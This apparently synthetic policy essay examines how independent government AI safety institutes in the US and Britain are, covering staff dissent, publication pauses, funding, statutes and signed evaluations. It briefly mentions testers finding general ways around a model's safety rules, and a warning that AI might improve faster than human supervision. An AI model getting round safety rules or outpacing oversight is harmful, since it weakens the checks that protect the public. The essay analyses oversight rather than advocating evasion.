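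FDA reviewers and AI evaluators both have to judge how much evidence is enough. But an FDA review leads to a decision that an official must sign, while an AI evaluation may not lead to any decision, and officials may act without an evaluation. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, apparently after a tip from another company. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the classified tests President Trump had ordered that month could not have started yet.

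### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 to test advanced models before and after release. It is a directorate of the science department, so ministers could reorganize it without asking Parliament. The Labour government that took office in 2024 planned a bill to make the institute an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but Rough (2026) told members of Parliament in *AI safety* that by October 2026 it had not introduced a law on this.

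Money is less of a problem for the AI Security Institute than for the US center. The institute lists funding of £66 million a year and technical staff from leading companies and universities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, without saying how many years it covers. It also said that OpenAI and Anthropic would help provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is a separate project, but ministers who rely on two companies for gifts of that size may be less willing to publish bad news about them.

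The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for an AI company. Unlike in the United States, British ministers have no layer of political appointees running agencies. The law also requires departments to hire officials on merit. Most employees can claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027, but whistleblowers are protected from their first day. An official who thinks she has been told to misstate a finding can complain to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers.

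The institute publishes a good deal. Its regular report on AI trends gives test results but no policy recommendations. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the first edition found that testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. But the report doesn't show whether anyone at the institute disagreed with it, or what the institute found but kept private.

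The institute's access to models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House may not have been the only obstacle.

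The administration then reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. British staff could not have prevented the interruption by objecting, because the decision was up to a foreign government and two foreign companies.

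The institute's leaders do have access to their own prime minister. On November 29 its two directors warned Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also said they were highly uncertain about this. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

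This is a kind of voice that the US center's staff are not known to have used since the pause on publication. But Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter supported that plan. How he would treat a warning that embarrassed him is still unknown.

### The revolt at the Alan Turing Institute

Staff have openly revolted at another public AI body in Britain, the Alan Turing Institute. This charity, founded in 2015, is the national institute for data science and AI and gets much of its money from the government. In March 2024, more than 180 people there signed a letter objecting to the appointment of four men to senior research posts. That December, as the institute closed projects and warned of redundancies, 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders.

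In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the institute to concentrate on defense and national security and called for new leadership. He suggested that its funding of £100 million over five years could depend on this. In August a group of employees complained to the Charity Commission. They accused the leadership of misusing public money and allowing a toxic culture, and warned that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave.

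The staff and the minister had both wanted new leadership, so it is hard to say which of them brought it about. The timing suggests it was the minister, since Innes stayed nine months after the letter of no confidence but only two after Kyle threatened the institute's funding. The institute also moved toward defense work, as he had asked. The case therefore resembles Gorsuch's departure from the EPA, where staff complaints mattered most once someone with more power took them up.

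The staff revolt is a weaker guide to disputes over AI testing. The employees were complaining about management, priorities and jobs, and nobody had ordered them to hide a dangerous result. They were not civil servants, and under charity law they could complain to a regulator. But the revolt shows that researchers in a well-paid field will sometimes sign letters of complaint instead of leaving.

### Independence

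Staff objections will rarely reverse an AI safety institute's decision to withhold or soften a finding if the institute has no legal duty to publish, no signed record and no outside ally who can force disclosure. The best precedent is NOAA in 2019, where even the acting head of the agency objected to a sentence and lost. The EPA's staff did better in 1982 and 1983 because House committees could subpoena the files, and the FDA's reviewers eventually got their way on Plan B because a judge could read their signed reviews.

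This prediction could fail because AI evaluators are hard to replace. The FDA's vaccine staff prevailed over the White House in 2020 without a court or a subpoena, helped by Peter Marks's threat to resign and by the companies' support. An AI institute may depend on three or four people for its biological tests, and a threat to resign from them could have a similar effect if companies supported them. But the Commerce Department dropped a well-qualified director of the US center after four days, so it may be less worried about losing experts than it should be.

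The prediction would be wrong if the center resumed publishing evaluations of American models and later documents showed that officials changed their minds after staff objected but before Congress, a court or a company had put any real pressure on them. It would look doubtful if staff won several smaller disputes in this way.

The Democratic takeover of the House in January 2027 will separately test how much allies in Congress help. If the EPA case is a good guide, subpoenas should produce at least some unpublished evaluations, possibly in closed session. If the Science Committee demands them and has received nothing by the end of 2028, allies in Congress help less than they did in 1982.

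The British institute can publish for now because ministers let it. Like the US center, it has no statutory basis, so a prime minister with other priorities could ignore the next letter. It is sometimes right for elected leaders to win such a dispute. A minister may know from intelligence reports that publishing a result would help an attacker, while the evaluator who wants to publish it may not know this.

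### Staffing

High outside pay and short service should make specialists more likely to leave than to start a long internal fight. In the toy example, doubling the pay a specialist gave up by staying also doubled the chance of influence she needed to make staying worthwhile. The closest evidence from real employees is Doherty and colleagues' study of senior executives, in which liberals left faster after Trump's election, some before he could change any policy.

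Turnover also weakens protection for the people who remain. In a unit of constant size where everyone has the same chance *q* of leaving each year, the share of staff with at least two years' service settles at

(1 − *q*)²

In an institute of constant size, about 88 percent of staff would have at least two years' service at the long-run federal departure rate of 6 percent a year. If 30 percent left each year, that share would be 49 percent, so about half the staff would still be in the period when US agencies and British employers can dismiss people most easily. They would also have fewer long-serving colleagues to tell them what normal practice used to be.

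Golden's civil rights lawyers are a good reason to doubt that institute staff will quit instead of objecting. The lawyers could find other work more easily than the engineers she interviewed, and they argued with their appointees far more. Objecting is less risky for people who can easily find another job. People who took a large pay cut to join a government institute also probably care about its work, as Gailmard and Patty's model would predict, and some may fight before they leave.

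AI specialists have also spoken out after leaving companies. In October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had quit over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Government evaluators may find it harder to speak out because their results can be classified as well as commercially confidential.

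The prediction would be wrong if several current employees of an institute filed formal complaints or signed a public letter while departures stayed at their usual level. A rise in departures alone would not confirm it, because AI companies may have raised their offers. A better test would compare departures from the US center before and after June 2026 with those from the British institute in the same months. Both recruit from roughly the same labor market, but only the US center was told to stop publishing. If departures rose equally at both, pay would be a more likely cause than the order. Neither publishes the monthly departure figures required for this comparison.

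Departures can be hard to interpret even when the person is named. On September 23, 2026, the British government announced that Jade Leung would give up her two full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave "personal circumstances" as the reason and said she would remain as vice-chair. The dispute over American models became public the next day, but nothing connects the two. Her departure matters mostly because she had been responsible for so much, including advising the prime minister, whose government the institute was supposed to inform impartially.

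### Credibility

An institute that withholds its results should lose credibility with people who could have checked them. Outside scientists could not have settled the most serious charge against NOAA's 2015 climate paper if the agency had kept its ocean record secret. Staff who seem partisan may also damage an institute's credibility, at least among people on the other side. Fear of such damage was part of the concern over Paul Christiano's appointment at the US center, although his critics objected to his ties to effective altruism rather than ties to a political party.

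There seems to be no direct evidence on how either problem affects trust in an AI safety institute, and the nearest comes from experiments on other subjects. In a 2021 study, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues showed people in Denmark and the United States different descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not persuade more people to take it.

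In a second experiment, the researcher Floyd Zhang told some Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less and were less interested in its articles on Covid vaccines. Biden supporters hardly changed their views. A staff letter criticizing a president's whole program might have a similar effect, but a scientist's complaint about one suppressed result is much less clearly partisan than an endorsement.

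The public may never have heard of an AI safety institute, so specialists' trust probably matters more than the public's, and the experiments didn't measure it. Companies may even prefer a discreet tester. NIST (2026) lists "confidential sharing of evaluation results" and permission to break developers' usage rules to find weaknesses among the terms of the center's agreements with AI developers. A company might not agree to such terms if it expected the press to report every weakness.

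Selective publication could do more damage than secrecy, because an accurate report on a Chinese model can look like propaganda if no report on an American model appears beside it. The same NIST presentation cites the administration's 2025 AI plan, which directs the agency to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", including evaluations of how closely the models follow the Communist Party's talking points. That helps explain why a report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out during the pause.

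In that case, however, outsiders could check the US center's finding without its help, because anyone can download GLM-5.2. The center judged the model to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills and found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model matched leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The tests covered different skills, so the British result only roughly confirms the center's, but it is a better reason to believe the center than its name or its director's résumé.

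A survey of security specialists could refute the prediction. Researchers could show them all the same finding about a model, tell half that the full methods are public and half that they are classified, and ask how much they would rely on the finding. If the answers hardly differed between the two groups, withholding results would reduce trust in an institute less than the NOAA case suggests. The specialists would still have less reason to believe a finding they couldn't check, so their trust might not match its credibility.

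### A founding statute

If an institute were established by statute, a minister or Commerce secretary could not abolish or redirect it on their own. Jay Obernolte's House bill would give the US center that statutory basis. The Brennan Center, which is critical of the administration, notes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority.

But a founding act matters less than the duties it contains. President Nixon created both the EPA and NOAA in 1970 by reorganizing existing offices. EPA staff had legal support in later disputes because laws such as the Clean Air Act set the agency's duties. An act that only established the AI center would protect its existence but leave officials free to withhold every result. If the act also required the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with a written reason for anything left out, staff and courts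 could enforce that requirement.

In Britain the main argument is over whether the institute should have power over companies. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn it into a regulator that can enforce safety standards. *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, recommends an independent technical body outside the department and argues that regulatory powers would threaten trust in it. A company may share less with testers who can punish it, but voluntary sharing can also stop quickly, as the events of September showed.

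The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy. One is the lack of legal powers to obtain models, and others include independent verification of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers. The committee, whose members come from three parties, also says that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's human rights committee wants a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain.

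A government could combine these ideas by giving the institute a right to test models and making an elected minister responsible for decisions about release. The testers would have less reason to fear losing access. But most leading developers are in the United States or China. Although a British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, it could hardly make an American company hand over an unreleased model that the US government had told it not to share.

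### Fixed terms for directors

A fixed term now gives a director in the United States much less protection against being dismissed for findings that leaders dislike. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies despite their terms, and courts are still deciding how far Congress can protect lower officials, who probably include the director of a small center. A term could still help a little. If the law had set a four-year term, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why one director left after days and the next after three months.

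A protected term also raises a democratic objection, because a director whose term outlasts a government can keep pursuing priorities that voters have rejected. The case for a protected term is stronger if the director controls only tests and findings, while ministers control the budget and the broad choice of subjects.

### Published methods and signed evaluations

An institute can publish how it tests models without publishing the most dangerous results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. NIST has drafted guidance on making AI evaluations transparent and reproducible. Publishing methods lets outsiders spot a badly designed test. But developers may train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, so an institute has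 to keep some questions secret and change them often.

At the FDA, a senior official can overrule a reviewer but cannot alter her finished review. An AI institute could adopt the same rule and have evaluators sign their findings, anyone who disagrees add a short dissent, and any official who withholds or overrules the result sign a memo explaining why. Elected leaders would still make the decision, but they could not present it as the evaluators' own conclusion.

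Secrecy is the obvious difficulty, because a dissent about a biological weapons test might be dangerous to publish. The institute could give classified dissents to a legislative committee and an inspector general, and publish only the number of them, which would at least show that disagreement existed. Signing a dissent could also expose staff to threats like those received by the two appointees at the center of NOAA's 2019 dispute, and leaving it unsigned would provide little anonymity in a team of three. As with eteplirsen, a file without dissents wouldn't prove that everyone agreed.

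### Outside replication

Protected staff can still make mistakes or share their leaders' biases, so a second team matters. The Federation of American Scientists would give this job to research centers with security clearances. Burnham went somewhat further in November and made independent verification one of his four principles for AI, with experts perhaps working inside the companies. An expert inside a company sees more than an outsider, but she may come to depend on the company for access, as the institutes already do.

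She also may not be free to publish what she sees. At the hearing where Burnham set out his principles, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those redactions may have protected real secrets, but if the company alone decides what to remove, readers can't tell whether it is protecting security or avoiding embarrassment. An inspector general or a cleared research center could compare the full text with the published version and report whether the cuts changed the conclusion.
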